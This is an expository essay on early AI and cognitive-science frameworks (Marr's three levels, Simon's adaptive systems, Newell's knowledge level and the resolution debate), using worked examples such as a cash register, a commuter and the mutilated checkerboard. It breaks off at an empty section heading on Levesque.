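# Newell's Knowledge Level, Arbib's Schemas and Anderson's Rational Analysis: Early Frameworks for Saying What an Intelligent System Is For

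## Why researchers wanted to state what an intelligent system is for

Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, several researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science proposed frameworks for describing an intelligent system by what it does and for what purpose. A framework applies to a whole class of systems, including people, animals and machines, whereas a model covers a single task such as recalling a list of words. The best-known framework comes from David Marr, who studied vision at MIT. Three more came from Allen Newell, Michael Arbib and John Anderson. Newell, a computer scientist, described a system by its goals, actions and knowledge, leaving out how it stores the knowledge. Arbib, who worked between computer science and brain theory, divided behaviour into units of perception and action that he could look for in neural circuits. Anderson, a psychologist, tried to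 use the structure of people's environment to predict how they remember and reason.

All four rested on the hope that someone who knows what a system is for can predict a good part of its behaviour without examining its internal workings. This hope is appealing when the system is a brain, because nobody can tell what procedure a brain follows by looking at it. Even a very small example shows how much of the hope is reasonable.

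### One program, three descriptions

One can describe a program that plays tic-tac-toe and never loses by that purpose alone, by its procedure, or by its hardware. The procedure might be to work through every possible continuation to the end of the game, or to look up the position in a table that a programmer prepared beforehand. The hardware need not be a computer in the usual sense. Marr (1982) uses the same game as an illustration in *Vision* and mentions that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built an ungainly but working machine that carries out the standard unbeatable procedure, using Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

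Purpose, procedure and hardware are three levels at which the same system can be described, each with its own vocabulary and regularities. Suppose the opponent in a tic-tac-toe game has two marks in a line, the third square is empty, and it is the program's turn. Anyone who knows the rules, and knows that the program never loses, can predict that it will either complete a line of its own or fill that third square. The same prediction holds for every unbeatable tic-tac-toe player, whether it searches for its moves or looks them up in a table, and whether or not it runs on electricity.

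Knowing that a tic-tac-toe program never loses is not enough to predict its first move. All nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play well, so predicting which one the program will choose requires knowing its procedure. The time it takes to move also depends on its procedure and hardware. If a wooden rod jams and the program makes no move, only the hardware explains the failure.

Computer engineers had worked with layered descriptions for years before anybody applied them to minds. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, laid out their usual hierarchy, which runs from electronic devices at the bottom through circuits and logic to programs near the top. Each level has its own laws, so a programmer can work with almost no knowledge of logic circuits, yet engineers can also define everything at one level in terms of the level below. Newell thought that whether a higher-level description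 fits a system is a fact about the system, not just a point of view, because only special electronic circuits can be described in terms of logic. He also regarded the levels as approximations, since an error at a low level can produce behaviour that nobody can explain in the vocabulary of the level above.

### Marr's cash register

Marr developed his own levels because he was dissatisfied with research on vision, where people either recorded from neurons or wrote one-off programs for toy scenes. He thought both groups had skipped the step of working out what problem vision has to solve. His example was the perception of surface colour. The light reaching the eye from a surface depends on both the surface's reflectance and the illumination, and the difficulty is to separate them. Edwin Land and John McCann had suggested using the fact that illumination usually changes gradually across a scene,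 while reflectance often changes sharply, as at the edge of an object. Filtering out the slow changes would leave those due to reflectance. By 1982 Marr no longer believed that this was a correct account of colour vision, but he kept it as an example of the right style of analysis, since the framework it had inspired did not depend on its being correct.

Marr's framework has three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the input and output, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementational level covers the physical machinery. Marr explained the levels using the example of a supermarket cash register.

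The cash register computes addition, which takes a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to a single number, 7, whether they are written in Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. Marr explained why it adds rather than multiplies by appealing to what shoppers find fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a basket should not change the bill. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, nor should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund should leave the shopper having spent nothing. Marr took it to be a theorem that these conditions define addition, so that the register's purpose uniquely determines the function it computes.

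The theorem is not quite right, because operations other than addition also obey the four algebraic laws that Marr pairs with his conditions (those for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses). For example, one can cube the two prices, add the cubes and take the cube root. Under this rule, a three-dollar item and a four-dollar item cost about $4.50 together, yet the order and grouping of the goods make no difference, an empty basket is free, and a refund cancels a purchase. Excluding this rule requires a further condition, such as that one more one-cent item always raises a bill by one cent. This is a minor problem for Marr's scheme, but it means that a statement of purpose settles what a system computes only if it contains enough constraints, and it is easy to overlook a missing one.

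The remaining levels are simpler. At the algorithmic level, one might represent numbers as Arabic numerals and add the rightmost digits first, carrying as needed. A child with a pencil may use the same method as a cash register, with entirely different physical machinery. Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so some phenomena need explaining at just one or two of them. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb is mainly a matter of physical mechanism. But a satisfying explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, must include the fact that the drawing has two plausible three-dimensional readings.

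Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) complain in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that most commentators on Marr's top level discuss what a system computes and neglect why, although the "why" is the part that requires looking outside the system. Their example is a brainstem network that helps to control the eyes. It receives signals that code the eye's velocity and integrates them to produce signals that code its position. Integration is the right operation because the distance an eye travels is the integral of its velocity. Theorists who knew this relation quickly inferred what the network must compute.

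Bechtel and Shagrir also discuss a thought experiment from advocates of working downwards from function. The advocates hold that someone given a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols will find its procedure much sooner after realising that it adds. Bechtel and Shagrir agree, but ask how anyone would find out that it adds. Marr's answer was to take cues from the environment, as with the eye, and they think he was too optimistic about how often such cues are obvious. Their criticism seems fair. The cash register is an easy case because everyone already knows what shops are for.

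### A well-adapted system hides its machinery

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who collaborated with Newell for more than two decades, compared administration to acting. A good actor's performance depends on the play, so a theory of good performances risks being a set of rules for acting well that contains no facts about actors. Simon looked for the missing facts in the ways that people fall short. If administrators adapted perfectly to their circumstances, one could learn nothing about administrators from watching them. They cannot adapt perfectly, and these failures, which he called the limits of rationality, give the subject its empirical content.

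In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996; first published 1969), Simon extended the point to everything that adapts to a purpose, whether or not anyone designed it. He distinguished the goal, the "inner environment" (what the thing consists of and how it works) and the "outer environment" in which it operates. Someone who looks at a snowy landscape can predict that many of the animals there will be white, knowing only that they hunt one another by sight and that natural selection or something like it has been at work. Economists similarly predict how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices under a new sales tax without studying how the firm makes decisions. In an essay for economists, Simon stated the general principle that once the goals are given, the environment alone determines what behaviour is rational.

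Adaptation has limits, and at those limits a system's inner environment begins to "show through". Under ordinary traffic a bridge is simply a smooth, level surface, and the properties of its materials become visible only when somebody overloads it. Because a well-adapted system behaves as its task requires, an observer can predict its behavior from outside, but an observer who sees only its successes learns next to nothing about its inside. Much of the later quarrelling over frameworks comes from people who wanted to predict a system this way and forgot that its successes reveal little about how it works.

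Simon's best-known illustration is an ant crossing a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the complexity comes from the dunes and pebbles, and the ant itself may be following very simple rules. Simon then proposed the same hypothesis for human beings, with two reservations. He confined it to thinking, and he counted the contents of memory as part of the environment to which a person adapts. The second reservation is important because it places most of what distinguishes an expert from a beginner outside the mind, so expertise no longer counts against the claim that the mind itself is simple.

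Simon's evidence included a puzzle in which the solver replaces letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT becomes a correct sum, given that D is 5. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten letters. Trying digits one letter at a time, and abandoning an attempt as soon as it leads to a contradiction, cuts the search to 68 branches. Starting with the most constrained columns removes nearly all trial and error. Once a solver has adopted one of these strategies, Simon observed, the course of the search depends only on the puzzle. An observer might work out the strategy, and might detect limits of memory from the mistakes, but would learn nothing specific about neurons. But because all the strategies solve the puzzle, the goal and the environment do not determine which one a person will use.

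Simon (1980), in *Cognitive Science: The Newest Science of the Artificial*, argued that the regularities psychologists observe in adaptive systems probably hold only within a limited range of environments, and that a proper statement of them has to mention the environment. He warned that experimenters who believe they are measuring properties of the nervous system are often measuring their subjects' histories. He also noted that economists use the "principle of rationality" sometimes to describe how people behave and sometimes to advise them. That ambiguity carries over into the frameworks of the following decade, two of which centre on a principle of rationality.

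Newell and Simon also had a theory of the machinery. Their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains structures of symbols and creates, modifies, copies and destroys them. Symbols here are physical patterns that can stand for objects or processes. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be such a system, and that any such system of sufficient size can be organised to have general intelligence.

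### The order of events

The frameworks date from the 1970s and after, but they grew out of earlier work, including Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932), a 1943 paper on purpose and feedback by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, Simon's 1947 book and Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948).

Arbib was the earliest of the three, with *The Metaphorical Brain* in 1972. Arbib (1981) described his units of perception and action in detail in a long handbook chapter, *Perceptual Structures and Distributed Motor Control*. In 1987 he restated the approach in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which printed commentaries alongside it, including *The centrality of instantiations* (Barnden, 1987).

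Marr took several years to settle on three levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) described four, including a separate level at which an algorithm becomes tied to particular mechanisms. The commonly cited three-level version comes from *Vision*, published in 1982, after Marr's death.

Newell presented the knowledge level at Stanford on 19 August 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *AI Magazine* printed it in the summer of 1981 and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982, so the same text appears under three different dates. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021), for example, quotes the 1980 address but dates it 1982. Newell's proposal reached its first audience before Marr's *Vision* was in print, although most bibliographies date both to 1982.

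Anderson was the last of the three. He developed rational analysis between 1988 and 1991 and published the book *The Adaptive Character of Thought* in 1990. Simon published a comment on rational analysis in 1991, and a footnote in his *The Sciences of the Artificial* refers readers to that comment for the same issue he had raised about administrators in 1947.

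## Newell's knowledge level: predicting an agent from its goals and knowledge

Newell built his address around the word "knowledge", which his colleagues used loosely. AI researchers in 1980 meant something fairly exact by "representation": the data structures in which a program holds a problem or its facts about the world, together with the operations that read and write them. By "knowledge" they meant, roughly, whatever a representation has. Newell thought the looseness was causing trouble. His evidence included a quarrel over logic, a puzzle about dominoes and a recent survey of the field.

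### The checkerboard and the survey

A checkerboard with two opposite corners removed has 62 squares, but 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares cannot cover it. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. A person who thinks about colours sees this at once, but someone who tries different ways of laying the dominoes faces a hopeless search. John McCarthy (1964), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, conjectured in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* that the problem would be very difficult for theorem-proving programs, because the colour argument does not translate readily into predicate calculus, the standard notation of formal logic.

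There is also a shortcut that doesn't use colour. A note later added to *A tough nut for proof procedures* describes a contest for the most "non-creative" proof, meaning one that brings in no outside idea such as colour. Marvin Minsky's entry worked along the diagonals. The diagonal next to a missing corner has two squares, and each must share a domino with a square in the next diagonal, which has three. That leaves one square in the diagonal of three, which must share a domino with a square in the diagonal of four, and so on. Continuing to the long diagonal across the middle covers three of its eight squares. The same reasoning from the other corner covers three more, leaving two uncovered.

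Many researchers concluded from such puzzles that although programs could already search, inventing a good representation must take some new kind of intelligence. Newell objected that this turned representation into a homunculus, a little person inside the machine who does the intelligent part. But he conceded that nobody had stated the problem of finding a good representation in a form that a program could tackle.

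Ronald Brachman of the research company BBN and Brian Smith of MIT ran the survey to learn how people working on knowledge representation understood their own work. Smith (1978) published the questionnaire in *How Is a Knowledge Representation System Like a Piano?* One question listed the world, a person's thinking about it, the language the person uses to describe it, and abstract knowledge about it. It also listed a program's data structures, the interpreter that works on them, and the resulting behaviour, and asked which of all these things represents which. Smith doubted that the field had a shared framework, but he thought the answers would probably have some coherence.

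About 80 replies came back, many on behalf of whole projects and typically about ten single-spaced pages long. In *Special issue on knowledge representation* (February 1980), Brachman and Smith reported an "astounding range and variety of opinions". One respondent called standard practice in the area "the scandal of AI". Brachman (1990), in *The Future of Knowledge Representation*, recalled that most groups were then building their own systems, which nobody else used. Newell read the replies and could not find even a short list of underlying issues that would classify the respondents. He did not regard this as a crisis, but he noticed how little attention anyone had paid to knowledge itself, and he took "What is knowledge?" as his own question.

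### A level above the program

Newell proposed that knowledge belongs to its own system level, above the levels that computer engineers already used. He described a level by the medium that the system processes, the components that do the processing, the laws of composition by which engineers put the components together, and the laws of behaviour that determine what the assembled system does. Directly below the knowledge level is the level of programs and data structures, which he called the symbol level. Below that is the register-transfer level, where a computer is made up of small stores that pass rows of bits to one another.

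| | Register-transfer level | Symbol level | Knowledge level |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | digital system | computer | agent |
| Medium | rows of bits | symbols and expressions | knowledge |
| Components | registers and functional units | memories and operations | goals, actions and a body |
| Laws of composition | paths for transferring bits | designation and association | none |
| Laws of behaviour | logical operations | sequential interpretation | principle of rationality |

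Engineers can take a description at any level they use and build, by routine means, a physical system that fits it. Whether this is possible depends on how the physical world works, so nobody can add a level to this hierarchy just by thinking one up. Newell therefore proposed, as a scientific hypothesis, that there is a distinct system level immediately above the symbol level, with knowledge as its medium and the principle of rationality as its law. He expected the hypothesis to turn out somewhere between "dead wrong" and "slightly askew".

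Newell described an agent as having a body, goals and knowledge. For simplicity, he treated the body as a set of actions. Each goal is knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent strives to bring about. The agent's knowledge is much simpler than a computer's memory. It has no maximum size or format, and the agent never forgets any of it. People often describe one another in these terms. Someone waiting in a restaurant may find it odd that a friend has not arrived, because the friend knows where the place is and promised to come.

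### The principle of rationality

Newell's law of behaviour is that if an agent knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. He specified no mechanism that connects the knowledge to the choice, and the law does not include a notion of a best action.

Often several actions lead to the same goal, so Newell added two auxiliary principles. He used "select" to mean putting an action into a set of candidates, from which the agent's actual behaviour must come. His principle of the equipotence of acceptable actions says that if two actions both lead to a goal, the agent selects both, and neither is preferable for reaching that goal. His principle of joint satisfaction says that when there are two goals, the candidates are the actions selected for both, since achieving both goals is better than achieving one.

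Suppose a commuter, Ana, wants to reach her office by nine and spend less than five pounds. She knows that a taxi (*a*) and the train (*b*) would both get her there in time, and that the train and walking (*c*) would both cost less than five pounds. Her first goal selects {*a*, *b*} and her second selects {*b*, *c*}. Only *b* is in both sets, so an observer can predict that Ana will take the train. The observer needs no theory of how Ana thinks, and the prediction would be the same for a robot with the same goals and knowledge.

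If Ana instead resolves to spend nothing at all, only walking serves that goal, so its set shrinks to {*c*}, which has no member in common with {*a*, *b*}. She will still do something, but the principles no longer favour any one action. Newell allowed the theory to include preferences between goals, so an observer who learns that Ana cares more about punctuality than about money can rule out walking. The observer still cannot choose between the taxi and the train. Adding a goal can also remove a prediction. If Ana has her original two goals and also wants some exercise, which only walking provides, the train achieves punctuality and thrift, walking achieves thrift and exercise, and no action achieves all three. Counting goals does not help, because the train and walking each achieve two.

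Trains run late, so the observer may also need to bring in probabilities and assume that Ana maximises expected value or minimises her greatest possible loss. Newell recognised that game theory and decision theory had already taken this approach, but he denied that it yields a principle that always determines the action. Decision theorists would reply that if a theorist gives Ana a complete numerical ranking of outcomes, one action will rank highest, barring ties. Newell answered in a footnote that such a ranking directly specifies every choice, and that a theorist who uses one has given up connecting actions to goals through knowledge of the world.

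That answer seems hasty, because if Ana assigns her numbers to outcomes, such as arriving late or paying ten pounds, she still has to know which actions produce which outcomes, and news of a rail strike will still change what she does. Newell is right, however, that to predict her action in every case, the observer has to know far more about what Ana wants than a short list of goals, and little of this is visible from outside.

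### Knowledge as whatever makes the principle work

Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. The definition therefore depends on the principle. He compared the principle to an equation in which knowledge is the unknown, and the data structures and processes of actual programs are the solutions.

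This defines knowledge by its function, so an observer can credit an agent with knowledge without finding a particular structure inside it. The knowledge doesn't have to be true either. Philosophers have traditionally required knowledge to be true and justified, but AI researchers assumed that any knowledge might contain errors, and Newell kept their usage. If Ana wrongly thinks that the trains are running and goes to the station, the observer should say, in Newell's sense, that she knows they are running.

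The observer can easily predict what an agent will do because most of what the agent knows concerns an environment that the observer can also see. The observer adopts the agent's goals, looks at the situation, works out what to do, and then describes the action instead of performing it. This requires no theory of the agent's mind or model of its workings, because the observer reasons with their own mind. Newell thought this explained why people find knowledge-level description so natural, though he noted, drawing on Jean Piaget's early work on egocentrism in children, that taking another's point of view is not trivial.

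An observer who predicts an agent by simulating its reasoning can ascribe to it only what the observer could work out from the same information. A weak chess player who simulates a grandmaster will therefore predict weak moves. The weak player can still expect the grandmaster to win, based on the grandmaster's goal and a general belief in their skill, but will be surprised by the individual moves.

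### How this level differs from the others

Newell listed four ways in which the knowledge level differs from the ordinary levels. One is that an agent has no internal structure to vary. Engineers normally get variety out of a level by connecting a few kinds of component in many ways, but two agents with the same possible actions can differ only in what they know and what they want. Another is that the principle of rationality connects knowledge, goals and actions in a single step, whereas behaviour at the ordinary levels builds up from components that each respond to their own inputs. Newell found precedents in physics, such as Fermat's principle that light takes the path of least time. Fermat's principle is compatible with the local laws that light also obeys, though unlike Newell's principle it involves a minimum.

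A complete description at an ordinary level also determines what the system will do next, but Ana's case showed that a complete description at the knowledge level may not. The remaining difference is in the medium. An engineer can point to the memory cells that hold a list of symbols or the voltages that make up a row of bits, but nobody can point to an agent's knowledge. The agent has a symbol system that lets it act as if it had the knowledge, and the observer uses another symbol system to predict those actions, but no physical structure in either system is the knowledge.

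Newell did not equate knowledge with data structures because, he argued, knowledge of the world does not fit into a finite structure. In his chess example, a good player who wants to win might act on whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it could do so next move, or whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were gone. The list of such questions has no obvious end. A table of the player's knowledge, with an entry for each action that would serve some goal in some situation, would be infinite. The player must instead generate only the relevant entries, as they are needed.

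Newell anticipated the objection that both the player and the chess position are finite. He replied that an observer cannot set a bound in advance on what the player might work out, because the knowledge level leaves out the processing that would set it. This does not show that the player's knowledge is infinite. The number of possible chess positions is enormous but finite, and a machine with fixed memory and time can draw only finitely many conclusions. For tic-tac-toe, a programmer could write out the whole table. Newell acknowledged in a note that agents with finite knowledge are possible but said that they would be extremely limited. His theory requires only that an outsider cannot list what the agent knows, which the chess example is enough to establish.

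### Representation as knowledge plus access

Newell used the distinction between knowledge and data structures to define "representation", a term that had caused much confusion. A representation is a symbol system that encodes a body of knowledge, which he summarized as "representation = knowledge + access". Access requires computation, so two representations can contain the same knowledge but differ in how much computation it takes to reach each part of it.

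The checkerboard shows how far what a system knows, in Newell's sense, can exceed what it can work out. Heule, Kiesl and Biere's *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* describes the usual way to encode the puzzle for a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a set of logical statements. Each place where a domino could lie gets one variable, and the statements require exactly one domino on every square. A 20 by 20 board needs 760 variables and 2,552 statements, none of which mentions colour. The impossibility of covering the board follows from those statements, so on Newell's account a solver that holds them already knows it. Yet at the 2018 SAT Competition, no solver could solve boards of 19 or 20 squares a side within 5,000 seconds. Solvers have improved since, but in *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) the solver Kissat still needs a proof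 of more than 65 million steps for a board of side 20.

Heule and colleagues found a method that takes much less computation and does not use colour. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side, so replacing the horizontal pair with the vertical pair in a full covering would give another full covering. A solver can therefore ignore every arrangement that contains the horizontal pair and still find a solution if one exists. Once they had excluded this pattern and a similar one everywhere on the board, an ordinary solver could easily finish the proof, even for a 50 by 50 board. They noticed the pattern while reading short steps in proofs that another program had generated.

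Programs can now find such representations themselves. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) gave a general-purpose coding agent sample formulas from each of 189 families and asked it to write a fast solver for each family. Many of the solvers reconstruct the original problem behind the formula and solve that problem by other means. One reconstructs a problem about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves it impossible by counting more rooks than the rows can hold, an argument much like the one about colours. The solvers cost an average of $37 each.

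This supports Newell against the researchers who expected representation to need a separate kind of intelligence, because a general agent wrote these solvers. Newell found in 1980 that there was no way to state the problem so that a program could work on it. Green and colleagues supplied one by measuring each solver's speed and checking its answers mechanically.

### The lady or the tiger

Newell accepted that the knowledge level often yields no prediction, and he used a short story by Frank Stockton to explain why. A king catches his daughter's lover and sends him into an arena with two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman whom he will have to marry on the spot. The princess finds out which door is which, and that the woman is her chief rival. She nods slightly towards one door, and her lover opens it without hesitating. Stockton ends by asking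 readers whether the woman or the tiger came out.

The princess wants to keep her lover alive, which only one door would do, and to keep him from her rival, which only the other door would do. No choice serves both goals, so an observer who knew everything she knows and wants still could not predict which door she will choose. Newell did not consider this a defect in the observer's model. "The dilemma belongs to the princess, not to the scientist," he remarked. She did resolve it somehow, but her way of doing so need not have a description at the knowledge level.

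Her lover is easier to predict, and his position shows how the method can go wrong. Like Newell's observer, he credits the princess with knowing what is behind the doors and wanting him to live, so he concludes that her nod points to safety and acts on it. If she also wanted something else, he has ascribed too few goals to her and may die as a result.

Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete because whole ranges of behaviour may have no description at that level. To understand them, an observer has to examine the processing at the symbol level.

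### Knowing everything that follows

The best-known objection concerns logic. Suppose that an agent has a set of statements *L*₁, …, *Lₙ*. Newell held that the knowledge to ascribe to it is everything that anyone could infer from them together:

*K* = { *p* : *p* follows from *L*₁ and *L*₂ and … and *Lₙ* }

Logicians call *K* the logical closure of the statements. It looks plainly false as an account of what people know, since a student who has learned the axioms of geometry does not know all the theorems. Newell reported that philosophers had repeatedly proposed this idea and always given it up because of such counterexamples.

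*Belief and Incompleteness* gives a comic example in which two chess programs are about to play. One asks the other whether it knows the rules, and it does. The rules determine whether White can force a win, so the programs agree that each of them must know whether White can, and conclude that there is no point in playing. But no foreseeable computer could search the whole game to find out.

Newell replied that the knowledge level is only an approximation, and often a poor one. It cannot be used to predict whether a person will remember a telephone number just looked up, or what somebody will know shortly after first meeting a set of axioms, and he acknowledged "whole meadows of counterexamples" like these. But it works well for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of figures. He granted that anyone can call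 a theory an approximation when it fails, but argued that his case was different because AI researchers had spent twenty-five years developing a second approximation, their models of search at the symbol level. These models describe how an agent gets from what it has stored to what it does, and why it reaches some conclusions and misses others.

Newell observed that in practice people mix the two levels. They assume that a friend knows her way home, but also that she may forget an errand, will see an implication only if she thinks it through, and will think less well under stress. Such mixtures are untidy, but they often predict better than the knowledge level alone.

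Contradictions are harder to deal with than missed theorems. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If Ana believes both that the office opens at nine and that it opens at ten, her beliefs imply both that taxis are free and that they are not, and an observer can derive any action from them. Most people probably hold a contradiction somewhere. Newell mentioned the problem and noted that, in general, no finite amount of effort will detect or remove contradictions, but he treated it as a weakness of logic as a representation. It is also a weakness in his method of ascribing knowledge, because it would make predictions about almost everyone useless. In practice, observers avoid the problem by drawing only the conclusions that seem relevant, but nothing at the knowledge level determines which those are.

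### Whether anything could refute it

Newell ended his address by wondering how anyone could determine whether the theory was correct in its essentials. His definition of knowledge makes this a serious worry. Suppose an observer ascribes to Ana the goal of reaching the office by nine and the knowledge that the train will get her there, but she stays in bed. The observer can decide that she did not know the time, that she had a stronger goal, or that her behaviour that morning falls outside the knowledge level. The principle of rationality still holds in every case, because knowledge is defined as whatever makes the principle hold.

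An observer can remove much of this freedom by ascribing goals and knowledge in advance. Newell thought that goals were stable enough to infer from past behaviour and that adults could sometimes say what theirs were. Someone who wrote down Ana's goals last week, checked what information she had this morning, and then predicted that she would take the train could be wrong. But the failure would show only that the principle, the goals and the knowledge were not all correct, and the observer would normally blame the goals or the knowledge.

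Claims about what a program knows are hard to refute, even though a programmer can inspect the program. Newell's example was a remark that a chess program cannot avoid a certain draw because it does not know about repetition of positions. He took this to mean that no amount of processing with the program's present procedures and data would lead it to avoid the draw. A programmer could try to refute this by rearranging the procedures without adding any facts. But Newell wrote that if the rearranged program succeeded, one should expect that extra knowledge had come from the programmer's mind, unless the success was an accident. The success would then count as further evidence that the original program lacked knowledge.

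Newell's hypothesis also places the knowledge level directly above a level of symbols, and this part is easier to test. Andrew Basden (2001), in *The Knowledge Level – A Philosophical Enrichment for the Next Twenty Years*, found surprisingly few major problems in the theory but argued that neural networks contradict this part, since they produce results that make sense at the knowledge level without any obvious symbol level below. He added that Newell had never justified his insistence that the levels are real features of the world, and that nearly everyone who used the idea had ignored that claim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had reached a similar idea independently, made no such claim and treated the description as dependent on the observer.

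Basden also called radical incompleteness a confusing concept, perhaps because it covers two kinds of failure. In the princess example, the observer can see beforehand that no prediction is possible, because the two sets of actions have no member in common. In the telephone example, a person who has looked up a number and wants to dial it has, at the knowledge level, everything needed to do so. The observer therefore confidently predicts that the person will dial the right number. If the person has forgotten it, the prediction is false, and the observer cannot detect the error at the knowledge level.

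Engineers handle this problem at the ordinary levels with design rules. A limit on how many inputs one output may drive, for example, marks roughly where a logic-level description of a circuit stops being reliable. Newell mentioned such rules but had none to offer for the knowledge level. They would have to come from a theory of memory and search that specifies how many digits a person can hold and for how long, or how many moves ahead a player can look in a minute. With such a theory, an observer could say in advance which predictions to trust, and the failure of a trusted prediction would count as evidence. Newell's reply to the objection about logical closure therefore leaves the knowledge level testable only in combination with a symbol-level theory, which has to supply most of the content that an experiment could refute.

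## What Newell's proposal changed in arguments about logic, expert systems and learning

A theory that is hard to refute can still help clarify an argument. In his address, Newell applied the knowledge level to disputes his audience knew well, the most heated of which was about logic.

### The quarrel over resolution

In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a method of proving theorems that uses a single rule of inference and suits machines. A program using it first rewrites its information as clauses, which are statements joined by "or". If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the program can cancel the two and join what remains into a new clause. To prove a statement, the program adds its negation to the clauses and looks for a contradiction.

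Suppose a program holds three clauses about Ana: "the station is closed or the trains are running", "the trains are not running or Ana takes the train", and "the station is not closed". To prove that Ana takes the train, the program adds "Ana does not take the train". It cancels this against the second clause, leaving "the trains are not running". It then cancels that against the first clause, leaving "the station is closed", which contradicts the third clause and completes the proof.

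Resolution works for any subject expressible in first-order logic, and many researchers believed that they now had a general reasoning engine. But a program with thousands of clauses can combine a vast number of pairs, each combination yields another clause to combine with the rest, and the rule gives no guidance about which combinations are worth making. According to Newell, it took about five years to become clear that resolution could not prove theorems that people find hard, or handle other kinds of problems, such as planning a robot's actions.

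The slogan of the reaction was "uniform procedures will not work". It produced new programming languages, such as Planner and Conniver, that had goals, search and pattern matching built in. It also left many researchers believing that logic was bad for artificial intelligence. They blamed logic in general for the failure of one proof method, and complained that logic was static and gave a programmer no control over the reasoning. In 1977 Patrick Hayes felt obliged to publish *In Defence of Logic*.

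Newell had been separating logic as a subject from logic as a method since the 1950s. The Logic Theorist, which he wrote with Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw, proved its first theorem in August 1956. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, recount that the three men did not regard discovering a proof as a deductive process. Their program searched by rules of thumb, as they thought people did.

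### Newell's settlement and McCarthy's refusal

Newell proposed that logic could do two jobs, and that resolution had failed at only one of them, which was to be the form in which an agent stores its knowledge and reasons with it. An agent needs to reach a great deal of knowledge quickly, and other data structures often work better for this than logic does. The other job is to analyse what an agent knows. Determining exactly what knowledge a diagram or a table contains requires working out what follows from it, and Newell thought this required logic whatever form the data took.

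Newell judged Nils Nilsson's new AI textbook by this standard. He thought Nilsson was right to discuss all representations in the language of predicate calculus, but wrong to introduce the calculus together with resolution, because this suggested to students that logic was mainly a way to solve problems.

Newell had already told McCarthy in public that logic was a tool for analysing knowledge and not for reasoning by intelligent agents, and McCarthy "denied it flat out". Yet McCarthy and Hayes had drawn a similar distinction in 1969, between whether a representation can express the relevant facts and whether a program can solve problems with it. Newell explained the disagreement by saying that McCarthy confused two questions: whether a piece of knowledge can be represented explicitly at all, and how to represent it in logic.

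They also disagreed about an example of McCarthy's. A program is told that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number, and that Pat dialled it. The program should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number, but leave open whether Pat knows Mary's number. This is awkward in logic because the obvious way to write the facts lets the program replace "Mike's number" with "Mary's number" everywhere, including in the statement about what Pat knows. Newell thought the difficulty disappeared if the program modelled Pat as an agent with a separate memory, since a fact about telephone numbers in the world does not change what is in Pat's memory.

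Other researchers had pointed out harder cases, in which the program knows only that Pat knows either Mike's number or his address, or that Pat does not know the number. Newell replied that the program then needs a description of Pat's memory instead of an example of one. But a description that uses "either" and "not" is already close to a logical formula, and the program has to draw conclusions from it. The example therefore supports McCarthy more than Newell acknowledged.

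Resolution also came back into use after the dispute. The SAT solvers that struggle with the checkerboard use resolution, Robinson's cancelling rule, to derive new clauses. They became useful when programmers found better ways of choosing which clauses to combine, so in Newell's terms the problem had been access to the knowledge.

### Sorting research by level

Newell applied the same division to his colleagues' work. MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It worked by backward chaining, which means starting from a possible conclusion and looking for rules that would establish it, then for rules that would establish their conditions, until it reached a question it could ask the doctor. Newell classed MYCIN as a contribution to the knowledge level because this technique was already well understood and the program's main achievement was to capture what medical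 experts knew.

Newell classed Hans Berliner's backgammon program, which had just beaten the world champion, as a contribution to the symbol level. Programs like it score a position with different formulas for different phases of the game. The score can jump where one formula replaces another, so the program may make a bad move just to stay on the better-scoring side of the boundary. Berliner discovered this effect and found a way to smooth it out. His work improved the play enormously, but Newell thought it added nothing to anyone's account of what there is to know about backgammon.

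The most disputed case was conceptual dependency, Roger Schank's scheme for turning sentences into diagrams of actors, actions and their causes. Hayes had reprinted one of the diagrams and called it pretend English, arguing that there was no effective way to know what it meant. Other critics had waited for a program that would produce the diagrams from sentences, and when Schank's group wrote one, called Margie, they found only the usual mechanisms. Newell replied that they should have looked for Schank's contribution in his simple causal model of the world, which gives a good first approximation to the meaning of many sentences. He compared Margie to a program that solves differential equations, which nobody expects to add to the mathematics.

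The reply answers the complaint that Margie contained nothing new, but not Hayes's, since someone who cannot tell what a diagram means cannot check whether it is a good approximation. The sorting also depended on Newell's judgement of where each project's main novelty lay, because, as he acknowledged, every project builds a whole system and so involves both levels. His judgement of MYCIN did not hold up well, as its developers found when they tried to teach from it.

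### Levesque: what a knowledge base can be told and asked

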